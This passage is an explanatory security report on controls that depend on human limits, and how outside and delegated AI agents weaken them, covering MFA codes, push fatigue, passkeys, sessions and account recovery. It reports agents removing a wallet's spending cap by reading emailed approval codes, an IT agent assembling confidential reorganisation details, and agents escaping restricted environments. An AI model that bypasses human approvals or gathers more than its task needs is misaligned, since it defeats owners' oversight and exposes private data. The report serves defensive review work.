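# Security controls that depend on human slowness, fatigue and physical presence, and how they hold up against AI agents

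## What it means for a control to depend on human limits, and how to find the dependence

A security control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects unwanted actions in a system. Examples include passwords, locked server rooms, caps on login attempts, rules that a manager must approve a payment, and software that raises an alarm when an employee copies an unusual number of files. Some of these work the same way against anyone or anything, but others work partly because people are slow, get tired, cost money to employ and can be in only one place at a time, or because a person on watch has time to read what is happening and step in. A control is human-dependent if its protection relies partly on such facts about people.

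Ordinary software weakened some of these controls decades ago, since a script can submit passwords far faster than a person can type them. But a script follows fixed instructions and usually stops when a page changes or it meets a question its programmer did not foresee. Much protection therefore still depended on varied work requiring a person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It can do much of that varied work without human slowness, fatigue or wages.

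It matters whose permission the agent has. An outside agent has none from the organisation whose control it meets, such as a criminal's agent at a bank's login page. A delegated agent acts with permissions that a person or an organisation gave it, such as an assistant that a company connects to its own mailboxes and files. One agent can be both. If a customer gives an agent the password to a bank account, the customer has authorised it but the bank has not. A reviewer at the bank has to consider that agent both as a stranger whom the login page should keep out and as a user who is already in.

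### The limits that controls lean on

Speed is the most familiar limit. A person needs seconds to type a guess and minutes to read a document, and a control can depend on that delay even if it has no built-in timer.

Stamina and attention are easy to mistake for speed. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which investigators reconstructed around 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. That averages one action every 22 seconds. A practised human operator could perhaps keep up that pace for an hour, but nobody could do so for 108 hours. Lorica also cites a company intrusion in which work that would have taken human operators roughly two weeks took less than ten hours. If two weeks means ten working days of eight hours, the work went about eight times as fast per hour worked, and the rest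 of the calendar time was saved by working through nights, weekends and breaks. These figures do not cleanly separate pace from endurance, because activity may come in bursts that an average does not show, and an agent can run several approaches at once. They do suggest that a reviewer who considers only speed will miss part of the change.

The cost of labour protects against attacks that are possible but not worth paying someone to carry out. Paying someone to research one stranger is cheap, but researching a million strangers this way costs about a million times as much.

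The last limit is having one body in one place. A person who must come to a counter, touch a device or carry a box out of a building can do so at only one site at a time, usually within sight of others. An agent has no body, so a control that requires one may stop an agent more firmly than it stops a person, provided that it checks for the body itself and not for a signal that usually comes with one.

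### Who has to be human: the restrained actor or the guard

Security controls can depend on people in two ways, which reviewers often conflate. Some controls rely on the actor they restrain being a human who would tire, give up, hesitate or find the job too expensive. Others rely on a human guard who watches, reads or approves, and who must be alert and fast enough to catch what is wrong.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing systems built from AI agents, lists duties that many security systems leave to people, such as noticing anomalies, challenging recommendations, approving changes, interpreting dashboards and intervening when automation misbehaves. These people have limited attention and often work under time pressure. According to the paper, if they lack the evidence to judge what is in front of them, human oversight becomes "an accountability ritual rather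 than a security mechanism". This weakness existed before AI agents, since a tired reviewer can also approve a human colleague's mistake, but agents add to the reviewer's workload and shorten the time available.

A person overseeing an AI system can fail by acting too late or by trusting the system too much. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, distinguishes the two. It uses "speed-oversight gap" for when a system acts faster than people can monitor, validate and approve, which leaves periods of unobserved or irreversible action. It uses "automation bias" for when operators have time to intervene but don't, because they over-rely on the machine's output. Adding staff to the night shift might reduce delays without reducing over-reliance. The number of agents also matters. Having a person approve an agent's actions, known as human-in-the-loop,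 is a common safeguard, but TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports doubts about recommending it everywhere once companies deploy thousands of agents.

Some controls depend on the limits of both the people who operate them and the people they restrain, and confusing the two does the most harm in these cases. Scientific peer review is an example from outside computing. Journals rely visibly on expert reviewers, but they were also protected by something less noticed, which was that writing a paper took so much effort that few people could flood a journal. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) lists that effort, along with professional norms of reciprocity, among the things that historically sustained the system, and points out that autonomous agents can generate scientific claims at scale with no matching increase in reliable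 scrutiny. According to *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), when submissions grow faster than reviewing capacity, the process "degrades from the inside while surface activity continues". An editor who sees only a backlog will conclude that there are too few reviewers, when the change began with papers becoming easier to write.

The human limit missing from delegated agents is often hesitation. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a contributor's article on the trade site CIO.com, describes a test of an internal IT-support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies without sending them. Starting from a routine request for access, the agent took less than two hours to piece together a reorganisation in progress that nobody involved had clearance to discuss. Every step stayed within policy, and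 no permission was wrong. The article argues that an analyst might have paused before chaining together a dozen sensitive queries, or felt seven steps in that something was off, and that organisations had come to depend on this "accidental safety property". The evidence is thin, because it is one person's account of one exercise, with no human analyst given the same access for comparison. A curious employee might have reached the same conclusion in an afternoon. Still, an agent that doesn't hesitate could plausibly uncover sensitive information without breaking any rule.

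*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that conventional access control relies on static permissions and predictable behaviour, and that an agent with legitimate access can still retrieve more than its task needs or pass data to an unsuitable outside tool. Written rules have a similar weakness. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, writes that an agent "does not consult your AI policy before acting" and operates within whatever permissions and pathways are available. This is slightly overstated, because a developer can put the policy into the agent's instructions and the agent may well follow it. But a staff policy works because employees read it, remember it and want to keep their jobs, so it is also a human-dependent control, and many inventories omit it.

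In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked frameworks for managing agents' permissions third in importance among areas of work. Some co-authors work for companies that sell testing or oversight of agents, a conflict the paper discloses.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a control's strength depends on who faces it is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles that security engineers still learn, then added two from the analysis of physical security that they warned apply "only imperfectly" to computers. One of these two, the work factor, compares the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password,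 which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. They wrote that one might consider it adequate if the attacker must enter each guess at a terminal, but that it would be a minor barrier against a large computer trying a million passwords a second.

At five seconds a guess, a person would need about 635 hours, or 79 eight-hour working days, to try every combination. The computer finishes in less than half a second. The password is the same in both cases, so its strength depends on who or what is guessing.

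Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the principle fits computers badly. Many mechanisms cannot be defeated by systematic trying, so an attacker can only wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation. They thought the length of such a search was very difficult to estimate. This caveat matters more now that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, argues that the old advice still holds and that defence still depends on several layers of protection and soundly built applications. This seems right for controls that never depended on the attacker's pace, but it does not help someone with a four-letter password, which is secure only if the attacker guesses slowly.

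Their glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule is meant to discourage abuse by giving a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. One example is a box to tick beside "I need this file for my work". An agent acting for a user can tick the box without anyone making that judgement.

Three decades later, the legal scholar Harry Surden argued in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that much of what people think of as legal privacy comes from structural constraints, which are physical or technical barriers that make some conduct difficult or expensive. Explicit constraints are deliberate, like a fence or an encryption algorithm, while latent constraints are side effects of the current state of technology. One of his examples of a latent constraint is the paper court record. Case files were public and contained social security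 numbers and financial details, but to find a particular number, a person had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large physical files and search through thousands of pages. People did this occasionally, but frequent and arbitrary searches took too much work, so society didn't have to decide whether to forbid them until courts put searchable records on public websites.

Two of Surden's lessons about latent constraints apply to security reviews. The first is that these constraints are hard to see, because few people ask what is preventing unwanted behaviour while it stays rare. The interest a constraint protects tends to enter public debate only after the constraint has begun to erode. An inventory compiled from policy documents will therefore miss the protections most at risk, since nobody wrote them down. The second lesson is that structural constraints tend to fail abruptly. People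 break a law more or less often as the odds of punishment change, whereas a structural constraint tends to be all or nothing. Surden's essay describes the loss as gradual in one place and sudden in another. Both can be true if the conduct gradually becomes easier and the protection disappears once the conduct is easy enough to be worth doing.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley presented in 2010, explains the economics behind that threshold. Herley wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the close to two billion Internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many took very weak precautions. He distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. Fraudulent email is scalable because ten million messages cost hardly more than five million once the attacker has the infrastructure, as Threatpost's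 *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* noted in its report of the talk. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so it makes sense only against the few people with far more than average to lose. Herley concludes that most users never experience most attacks.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines an attack as scalable if C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, so that doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost. An attack is non-scalable if C(N) grows in proportion to N. An attacker who wants money also needs the average gain per attack, counting failures, to exceed the average cost. Attacks that can't be fully automated don't scale, and neither do attacks that require physical proximity, because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the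 name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI agents lower the cost of researching each target, but they do not strictly make these attacks scalable in Herley's sense. An agent that researches a million people still uses computing time for each of them, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that researching one target costs $30 in wages and brings in $2 on average. A sensible criminal would not do it. If the computing time costs 50 cents instead, the same research makes a profit of $1.50 per target. Nearly everyone then loses the protection that the expense of research gave them, even though no control has visibly broken.

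Other obstacles may remain, and Herley's analysis helps identify them. An attacker must pick out the people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker must find outward signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If cheaper attempts make one success in 200 enough, the factor drops to 50. The attacker must also turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive a reversible payment and send it on by an irreversible route. Each mule is good for only one or two uses, and Herley considered recruiting them the bottleneck in the theft of bank passwords. An agent does not remove that bottleneck just by doing the research faster. But Herley's analysis covers only attackers who want a profit. A delegated agent that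 searches a company's files for an employee does not weigh the possible gain against the value of its time, so a control cannot rely on the search being too much trouble.

The literature had so far treated human limits mostly as accidents. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), the law professor Ohm and the computer scientist Frankle examined systems that engineers had slowed deliberately. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, to reduce the advantage of high-frequency traders. The iPhone locks for longer and longer periods after wrong passcodes. Ohm and Frankle call such a design desirable inefficiency because it looks wasteful if the only goal is to solve the basic technical problem, but makes sense if the designer also wants to protect a human value such as fairness or trust. They say their work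 picks up where Surden's left off. When technology removes a latent constraint, a regulator can replace it with a designed one and tune it. They propose a "server on Mars", a compulsory delay of at least four minutes before a facial recognition service returns a name, so that a stalker learns a passer-by's identity too late to use it.

A reviewer needs to know whether the slowness comes from the system or from the person using it. In the iPhone settings that Ohm and Frankle reproduce, the first four wrong passcodes bring no delay, the fifth brings one minute, the sixth five, the seventh and eighth fifteen each, and the ninth an hour. A dedicated chip in the phone enforces these 96 minutes of waiting, even after a restart. If the owner has switched on the erase option, ten wrong entries in a row wipe the device. Because the phone imposes the delay, an agent has to wait as long as a person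 does. The court archive, by contrast, was slow to search because the person searching it was slow. A deliberately designed delay can also depend on how people behave. A four-minute delay defeats a stalker only because the passer-by has moved on by then, and Ohm and Frankle concede that a child playing in a park might require a much longer one. A delay that works only because waiting annoys people is unlikely to deter an agent.

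### The review procedure

The procedure below applies these ideas by reviewing documents and talking with staff, without trying to defeat a live system.

1. **List the controls.** Each entry should be a single mechanism, such as "the account locks after five wrong passwords", because "login security" is too broad to judge. Add the latent ones. Staff can usually name them if someone asks what would be a nuisance to do a thousand times, or what a colleague would be bound to notice.

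2. **Complete the sentence "this works because a person..."** An ending such as "would give up", "cannot type that fast" or "has to come in" means that the control depends on the restrained actor. If the ending is "will notice" or "reads each request", it depends on a guard. Some controls need both sentences, and each gets its own line. If no ending is true, write that down too, since it is already most of a verdict.

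3. **Put an outside agent in that person's place, and then a delegated agent.** Ask each time whether the sentence is still true. Where the person is a guard, the guard stays, and the agent takes the place of whoever the guard watches.

4. **Look for public evidence.** Incident reports, published tests and official guidance all count. Note the date and, where possible, the AI model, because a task that defeated agents two years ago may be routine today. If nothing public exists, record that the verdict rests on reasoning alone.

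5. **Record a verdict, with the reason.** A control *holds* if its protection is essentially the same when the actor is an agent. It *weakens* if the agent removes part of the protection and something of value remains, such as a second cost or a check that does not depend on people. It *fails* if the human limit was all or nearly all there was. Outside and delegated agents may need different verdicts.

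The reason for a verdict matters more than the verdict itself, because a later reader can see from it what would change the verdict. A full review repeats the steps for every control on the list, then covers repairs and tests.

### A long random key and a tedious form

The first example is a secret key of 128 random bits that protects an archive of files. The sentence "this works because a person..." has no true ending for this key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Saltzer and Schroeder's fast computer, at a million tries a second, would need around 10²⁵ years to try them all, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need more than ten trillion years, so the key holds against an outside agent that guesses. Ohm and Frankle observe that cryptographers aim for exactly this imbalance, where access is hopelessly inefficient for an adversary but nearly effortless for anyone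 with the right credentials.

The reason to record is "too many values to try", which covers only guessing. A flaw in the software around the key, or a mathematical shortcut through the encryption method, would be one of the indirect routes for which Saltzer and Schroeder could offer no estimate. If the owner has given a delegated agent the key, the key still keeps everyone else out, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with the files. Whatever restrains a keyholder, such as a staff policy or a colleague who reads the access log, needs its own entry, and that entry may well be human-dependent.

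Suppose a court releases case files through a web form that has thirty fields and covers one file at a time. There is no fee, nobody checks the answers, and the file arrives automatically. Officials regard the form as a safeguard against bulk collection of personal details, and for years nobody has collected them in bulk. The form works as a safeguard because a person gets bored after the first few files. An outside agent does not get bored, so the control fails. It also fails with a delegated agent, even without bad intent. A law firm's AI assistant told to find everything about a company may request four hundred files, where a human clerk would have stopped at six and asked whether the partner really wanted the rest.

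Public evidence for that verdict predates AI agents. Surden's court records lost their protection when they became easy to search, and journals now face the same pressure because text has become easy to generate. A small change to the form would change the verdict. If a clerk had to read every request before releasing a file, the description of the control would need a second sentence, about a guard. The verdict would then probably be "weakens", because the clerk could still refuse suspicious requests as long as there were no more than one clerk could read in a day.

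## Login codes, approval taps and proof of physical presence

Many login systems rely on the account holder to keep intruders out, because nobody gets in until that person types a code, taps a phone or touches a security key. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks for two or more independent proofs at login, usually a password and one of these acts. According to *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, an article by Cisco's security research group Talos, MFA has made bulk attacks with stolen or guessed passwords much less effective. Talos thinks this is a large part of why attackers now put so much effort into getting around MFA.

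### Why independence matters more than the number of factors

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three factors: something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a phone) and something you are (such as a fingerprint). Requiring two factors helps only to the extent that an attacker who gets one does not also get the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in a given year a thief has a 5% chance of learning an employee's password and a 2% chance of getting control of the employee's phone. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand. If the employee keeps the password on the phone, whoever controls the phone has both, and the chance rises to 2%, twenty times higher, even though login still requires the same two things. Adding a third proof that arrives on the same phone would leave the chance at 2%.

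The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the rules for logging in to federal systems. The current version is SP 800-63B-4, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter on login methods, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, covers out-of-band authentication, in which a secret travels over a second channel separate from the login screen. Both channels may end on the same device only if the device does not leak information from one to the other "without the claimant's participation".

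Two-factor login depends on the two factors being independent, which was easy to overlook while the device was a phone in one person's hand. An AI agent that can use the browser and read messages on the same phone routinely carries information between the two channels. The factors are then no longer independent, even though nobody has stolen anything. The user only had to click a button that connected an assistant to a mailbox. A reviewer who already checks which single theft would expose both factors should also check which single permission would.

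### What each type of proof shows

A code sent by email or text message shows only that someone can read the channel, not that they hold a particular device. A mailbox, for example, may be open on a laptop, an office computer and an assistant's account at once. NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication, but the ban does not cover codes that confirm an email address is valid or help a user recover a lost account.

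NIST still permits login codes sent by text message or phone call, but it classes this method as "restricted", the only one in that class. An organisation that uses it must offer users an alternative, tell them about the risks and have a plan for when NIST stops accepting it. NIST also advises checking for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card, because a phone number can be moved to another device.

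An authenticator app can produce a login code without receiving a message. The app and the server share a secret key, and each combines it with the current time or a counter to calculate a short code, often six digits long. A time-based code must change at least every two minutes. A correct code shows possession of the key, but not necessarily of the user's phone, because NIST allows users to export the key and store it with a synchronisation service when they change phones. How much the code proves then depends on which people or software can open that store.

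With a push notification, the server sends a request to an app on a registered phone and the user taps to approve it. The tap shows that someone with access to the phone responded, but it is weak evidence that they knew what the request was for.

A security key is a small device that holds a private cryptographic key, and a passkey is the same kind of credential on a phone or computer. To log a user in, the website sends a new random challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature against the public key it stored when the user registered. The signature also covers the website's address, so one obtained by a fake site won't work on the real one. One-time codes lack this protection, because a fake site can pass on a code that the user types in. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps its secrets from an impostor without relying on "the vigilance of the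 claimant". Of the methods above, only security keys and passkeys can qualify.

Some passkeys synchronise across a user's devices, while others never leave a single device. NIST requires passkeys that stay on one device at its highest assurance level. For a reviewer, the difference is again independence, because a synchronised passkey is only as separate from the user's other accounts as the service that copies it.

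### Presence, verification and intent

Security keys and passkeys follow WebAuthn, a web standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. The current edition, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026. It distinguishes two checks that people often treat as one.

The test of user presence checks only whether someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. It requires no PIN or fingerprint recognition, so a colleague can pass it as easily as the owner. User verification is stricter. To distinguish one user from another, the device requires a PIN, password or fingerprint before it signs. This tells the website that the same user has returned, but does not identify the person. W3C adds that the same user might not be the same natural person, because several people can register fingerprints on one device or know its PIN.

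A website that wants the user verified has to ask for it. W3C's sample code uses the default setting, "preferred", which means that the browser tries to get the user verified if it can. A company may therefore believe that its staff log in with a key and a PIN when its server would accept a touch alone. NIST requires the server to treat the login as having one factor if the device reports that the user gave no PIN or fingerprint. A reviewer can find out whether the server does this by asking whoever configured it.

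A report of user presence is good evidence that someone was physically present only if software on the user's computer could not have produced it. W3C permits authenticators that are separate hardware, such as a USB key, and authenticators that are software on an ordinary computer. A website can request an attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device holds the key. If it doesn't, its operator does not know which kind of authenticator the user has.

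Under NIST's definition, a login process demonstrates authentication intent if the user must respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malware or other software on the computer to use someone's credentials without their knowledge. Pressing a button on a security key qualifies, as does removing and reinserting the key. A face scan may not qualify, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face during ordinary use. NIST therefore requires a separate tap.

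NIST also accepts typing in a one-time code as a sign of intent. This made sense when only a person could read a code in one place and type it in another. An agent that can see the code can do the same, so the typing is no longer evidence of a person's intent. NIST's example of malware suggests that a method remains good evidence only if it requires something that software on the computer cannot do, such as pressing the button on a separate key.

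Having a security key near the computer is weaker evidence that its owner is present than a touch on the key. NIST requires a key that connects wirelessly to be within 240 metres of the computer, a figure it took from the maximum expected range of Bluetooth. This is a useful barrier against an attacker in another country, but the key can be near the computer when its owner is not.

A touch does not show that someone understood what they were agreeing to. W3C defines user consent separately, as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, and says that sites often use a gesture such as a touch to indicate it. The history of push notifications shows that people can approve a prompt without understanding it.

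### Wearing a person down with prompts

In September 2022 an attacker got into the internal systems of the ride-hailing company Uber through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the attacker was kept out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts, gained elevated permissions in tools including Slack, posted a message to the whole company and downloaded some internal messages and financial information. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or its customers' accounts.

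The control depended on the contractor, who refused several times and gave way once. Such attacks were common by then. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that Microsoft counted about 6,000 attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that someone who has a password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time, and the user may press accept by accident or just to make them stop. Security staff call this MFA fatigue.

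Weinert (2022), writing as Microsoft's director of identity security, reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every unwanted prompt had a 1% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one acceptance in n prompts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for 5 prompts, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. A control that stops 99% of single attempts is therefore much less reliable if attackers can keep trying without limit. Capping the number of prompts at three would keep the chance just under 3%.

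This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that prompts succeed independently, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Weinert's figure is a share of users, not a chance per prompt. If one user in a hundred accepts every prompt and the other ninety-nine accept none, 20 prompts to one account succeed 1% of the time, the same as a single prompt, and a cap achieves nothing. If people instead tire, so that the chance starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with each further prompt, 20 prompts succeed about 70% of the time. People might also grow suspicious after the third prompt and call the help desk, in which case the later prompts hardly matter.

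The best public data come from Duo, Cisco's MFA product. Cisco Talos examined 15,000 push attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and found that users accepted 5% of them. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. This seems at first to refute the idea that each prompt has an independent chance of being accepted. If attackers had been willing to send everyone 50 prompts, and each had an independent 1% chance, only about 12% of acceptances would have come within the first five.

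But Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers usually sent a few prompts and moved on to the next person, so few users received a sixth. Acceptances would then cluster among the early prompts whether people tire, grow suspicious or respond the same way each time. Finding out which of these happens would require the acceptance rate for the tenth prompt among people who received ten, which Cisco Talos does not give.

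In the American data, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when people are logging in for the day and expect a prompt. This timing suggests that many victims may have been confused about which login they were approving, rather than tired. If so, "fatigue" is a poor name for most of these cases, though it fits the Uber contractor well.

In the first quarter of 2024, users accepting fraudulent prompts was the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Cisco Talos responded to. This figure is a share of incidents, so it does not belong in the formula. IT Brew's summary could be misread as saying that users accept a quarter of unwanted prompts.

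A cap on prompts is worth having whether people tire or the chance of acceptance stays constant. It helps a great deal in the first case and somewhat in the second, and its only drawback is some inconvenience for honest users with a bad connection. NIST recommends, but does not require, that systems which send push notifications limit the number or rate of them since the last successful login. A cap on each account still allows an attacker to send prompts to many accounts. If an attacker holds 200 stolen passwords and each owner gets one prompt, the 1% figure gives an 87% chance that at least one of them accepts. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, which is much more reasonable here because 200 different people make them.

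Number matching deals with this gap. The login screen shows a number, and the user must type it into the app on the phone. A person who did not start the login cannot see the number, so an absent-minded tap is no longer enough. Weinert reported that in studies with live customers, number matching together with details of the location and the application "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks". He was describing his own company's product and gave no sample size, but Microsoft acted on the result. SC Media reported that the company would start enforcing number matching in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

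NIST has since stopped accepting methods in which the user taps to confirm that two values match, because people who receive a stream of requests approve them without comparing the values. The user has to transfer the secret from one device to the other, and picking it from a short list does not count, since a person could guess. NIST also asks for at least six digits, while the version that Weinert described used two. Even two digits help a good deal, because someone who types a random number to dismiss the prompt will be right only about once in a hundred times.

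An outside agent changes less here than one might expect. Sending prompts never took patience, because ordinary software can do it, and only the account holder got tired. With number matching, an attacker has to get the number to the victim by some other route, as Weinert points out, and persuade the victim to type it in. AI makes both that persuasion and research on targets easier, so number matching probably loses some of its strength, though Weinert's and Cisco Talos's figures don't measure how much.

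### What happens after the login

Users dislike being asked for proof, and giving it takes time. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people who used Duo, found that approving a push took nearly eight seconds on average. Someone who clicks through 300 pages in a working day would spend nearly 40 minutes on approvals if every click required one. Websites therefore check once and then trust the requests that follow. This period of trust is called a session, and in a browser it usually depends on a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every request.

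WebAuthn covers the login but not the session that follows. According to W3C, once the server has verified the signature, it does whatever it would otherwise do after a successful login, such as setting cookies. NIST also separates the two, accepting browser cookies as short-term secrets for keeping a session going, but not as proof of identity.

An accountant might log in with a security key and a fingerprint at nine o'clock, then at noon tell an AI agent in the same browser to sort out the supplier invoices. The agent's requests carry the accountant's session cookie, so the server treats them as coming from a user who proved presence and identity to a high standard. That proof is genuine, but it is three hours old and was given for logging in, not for handling the invoices, and the accountant may no longer be at the computer. A better security key would have made no difference, because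 the agent uses the session that the login created.

Criminals exploited this gap before agents did. Cisco Talos lists stolen session tokens among the ways attackers got past MFA in cases its staff handled, and warns that a stolen session can still work after the victim changes the password. Defenders have responded by trying to detect sessions on unfamiliar devices. A delegated agent may escape this detection, because the user often runs it on their own computer.

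Shorter sessions help a little. If the system asks for proof again every hour, an agent that the user has forgotten about will stop within the hour. But a user waiting for an agent to finish a task has every reason to approve the login prompt and carry on. Unlike a session cookie, the tap shows that the user is there and wants the work to continue, but it doesn't show that the user knows what the agent will do next. The approval has to be tied to one exact action to show that.

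The log is also less useful as a record, because it lists everything under the accountant's name. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) traces this to organisations having designed their identity systems mainly for human users. Many proposed fixes start by giving the agent its own credentials.

### Codes that the agent can read

The problem starts earlier if the agent can also receive the login code, as is now common. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, a free personal agent that spread quickly after its release in November 2025, as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including their inbox and calendar. Anyone who gives an agent access to their inbox also gives it every login code that arrives there, though users do not think of this as handing over a login factor.

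An emailed code works because a person has to open the mailbox and read it, but an agent that has been given access to the mailbox can read the code itself. In *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on 7 of 10 models managed at least once to remove a digital wallet's spending cap, which an emailed code was meant to keep under the owner's control. The wallet's provider has since warned in its documentation against giving agents access to email, but the warning works only for people who read it and give up the convenience.

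The paper also gives a theoretical reason why better codes would not solve the problem. If everything a person sends to a service passes through one computer, and the agent controls that computer, the agent can send any message the person could have sent. The service cannot distinguish the two, however clever the code. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval system of this kind can guarantee that a human approved. A guarantee requires something the agent does not control, such as a separate device, or a place like a bank branch where people deal with each other in person.

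The paper also proves that a separate device is necessary but not sufficient. The service needs evidence that the key used to sign an approval is stored inside such a device, because otherwise it could not tell that key from one the agent made. According to the paper, authenticator apps and hardware wallets generally fail to meet the full requirements.

These results assume an agent that has taken over the user's whole computer. The paper calls this a strong assumption and defends it by citing agents that have escaped from their restricted environments. Most delegated agents today have narrower access, perhaps to a browser and a mailbox. An ordinary authenticator app on the user's phone still helps against these agents because they can't see the code. A reviewer can get most of the benefit without the theorem by listing where each code arrives and what the agent can open, then checking whether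 the two lists overlap.

### Account recovery

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every login system needs a way to recover access. Reviewers often leave this route out because it belongs to the help desk, but a login can be no stronger than its recovery route. If a company requires a security key at login but restores access to anyone who can receive an email, an attacker who controls the mailbox can get into the account without the key. NIST's exemption for emailed recovery codes allows systems that follow the current standard to use a mailbox as part of recovery.

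A 2026 incident at Meta shows how account recovery can let attackers in. Meta had given Instagram users an AI-assisted support tool for regaining access to locked accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, disclosed that outsiders had used the tool to reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) reports, from a filing with the state of Maine, that the hijackings began around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May, more than six weeks later, and disabled the tool the same day.

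The filing gives a total of 20,225 people. Meta's letter describes this count as an upper bound, since some of the logins may have come from the rightful owners, and SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* also says the true number may be smaller. Whittaker, however, writes that Meta notified "at least" that many. The accounts reportedly affected included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

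The press reported that hackers had tricked a chatbot. Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check whether an email address belonged to the account. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but if its account is accurate, an ordinary web form with the same fault would have done the same damage. A human support agent might have noticed something odd about so many requests, though human help desks have a poor record too. Cisco Talos's list of real cases includes attackers who talked IT staff into registering the attacker's own phone for MFA.

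The attackers in this case were people, as far as anyone has reported, and the AI was the service's support tool. The tool could reset a password but could not supply a second factor, so a reset let intruders into only those accounts without two-factor authentication. If the tool had been able to reset both, two-factor authentication would not have protected the other users.

### What still holds

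The table below gives the verdict for each check under the review procedure. The verdicts for outside agents assume that the agent already has the password, since otherwise it would not reach the second factor. The verdicts for delegated agents cover only the login itself. After login, the agent inherits the session whichever check was used.

| Check | Outside agent | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|
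| Code by email or text | Weakens: persuading a person to pass it on gets cheaper | Fails if the agent can read the mailbox or messages |
| Code from an authenticator app | Weakens, for the same reason | Holds if the secret is on a device the agent cannot reach |
| Push with a simple tap | Holds, but was already weak against people | Weakens: the user taps to let the agent carry on |
| Push with number matching | Weakens slightly: someone must still talk to the victim | Holds if the phone is out of the agent's reach |
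| Security key with touch and PIN or fingerprint | Holds | Holds if the key is separate hardware |

A control can hold up against AI agents and still be poor, and the simple approval tap is an example. The "weakens" verdicts for outside agents are based on reasoning about the cost of persuasion, so published figures on AI-run persuasion at login could change them in either direction.

Critics of presence checks object that a touch proves only that someone was there, and that person may have done it as a favour or for pay. NIST expects families to share a phone that receives login codes and advises public services not to forbid this sharing. Cisco Talos's responders have dealt with employees who knowingly helped an attacker by clicking "allow" on the attacker's prompt. A user may also look for a way to pass approvals on to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues define a stronger kind of approval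 system that resists this, and suggest that users might do it out of laziness or to blame the agent later for something they wanted done.

The objection is right about identity and attention, because no presence check can show that the right person touched the key or that they were thinking when they did. It is much weaker as an argument about outsiders. A stranger who hires someone to press buttons still needs the particular key that the account holder registered and carries. To get into 10,000 accounts this way, a criminal would need 10,000 registered keys, which cheap labour does not provide.

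The barrier is lower for insiders and users who want to delegate, but it still exists. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a machine that presses the button whenever the agent asks, but they call having to do so "a significant barrier". They add that physical contact makes responsibility clearer afterwards. A user can plausibly claim that an agent exploited a software flaw without the user's knowledge, but it is much harder to claim that the agent physically touched the key.

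## Tests that a visitor is human, and checks at sign-up

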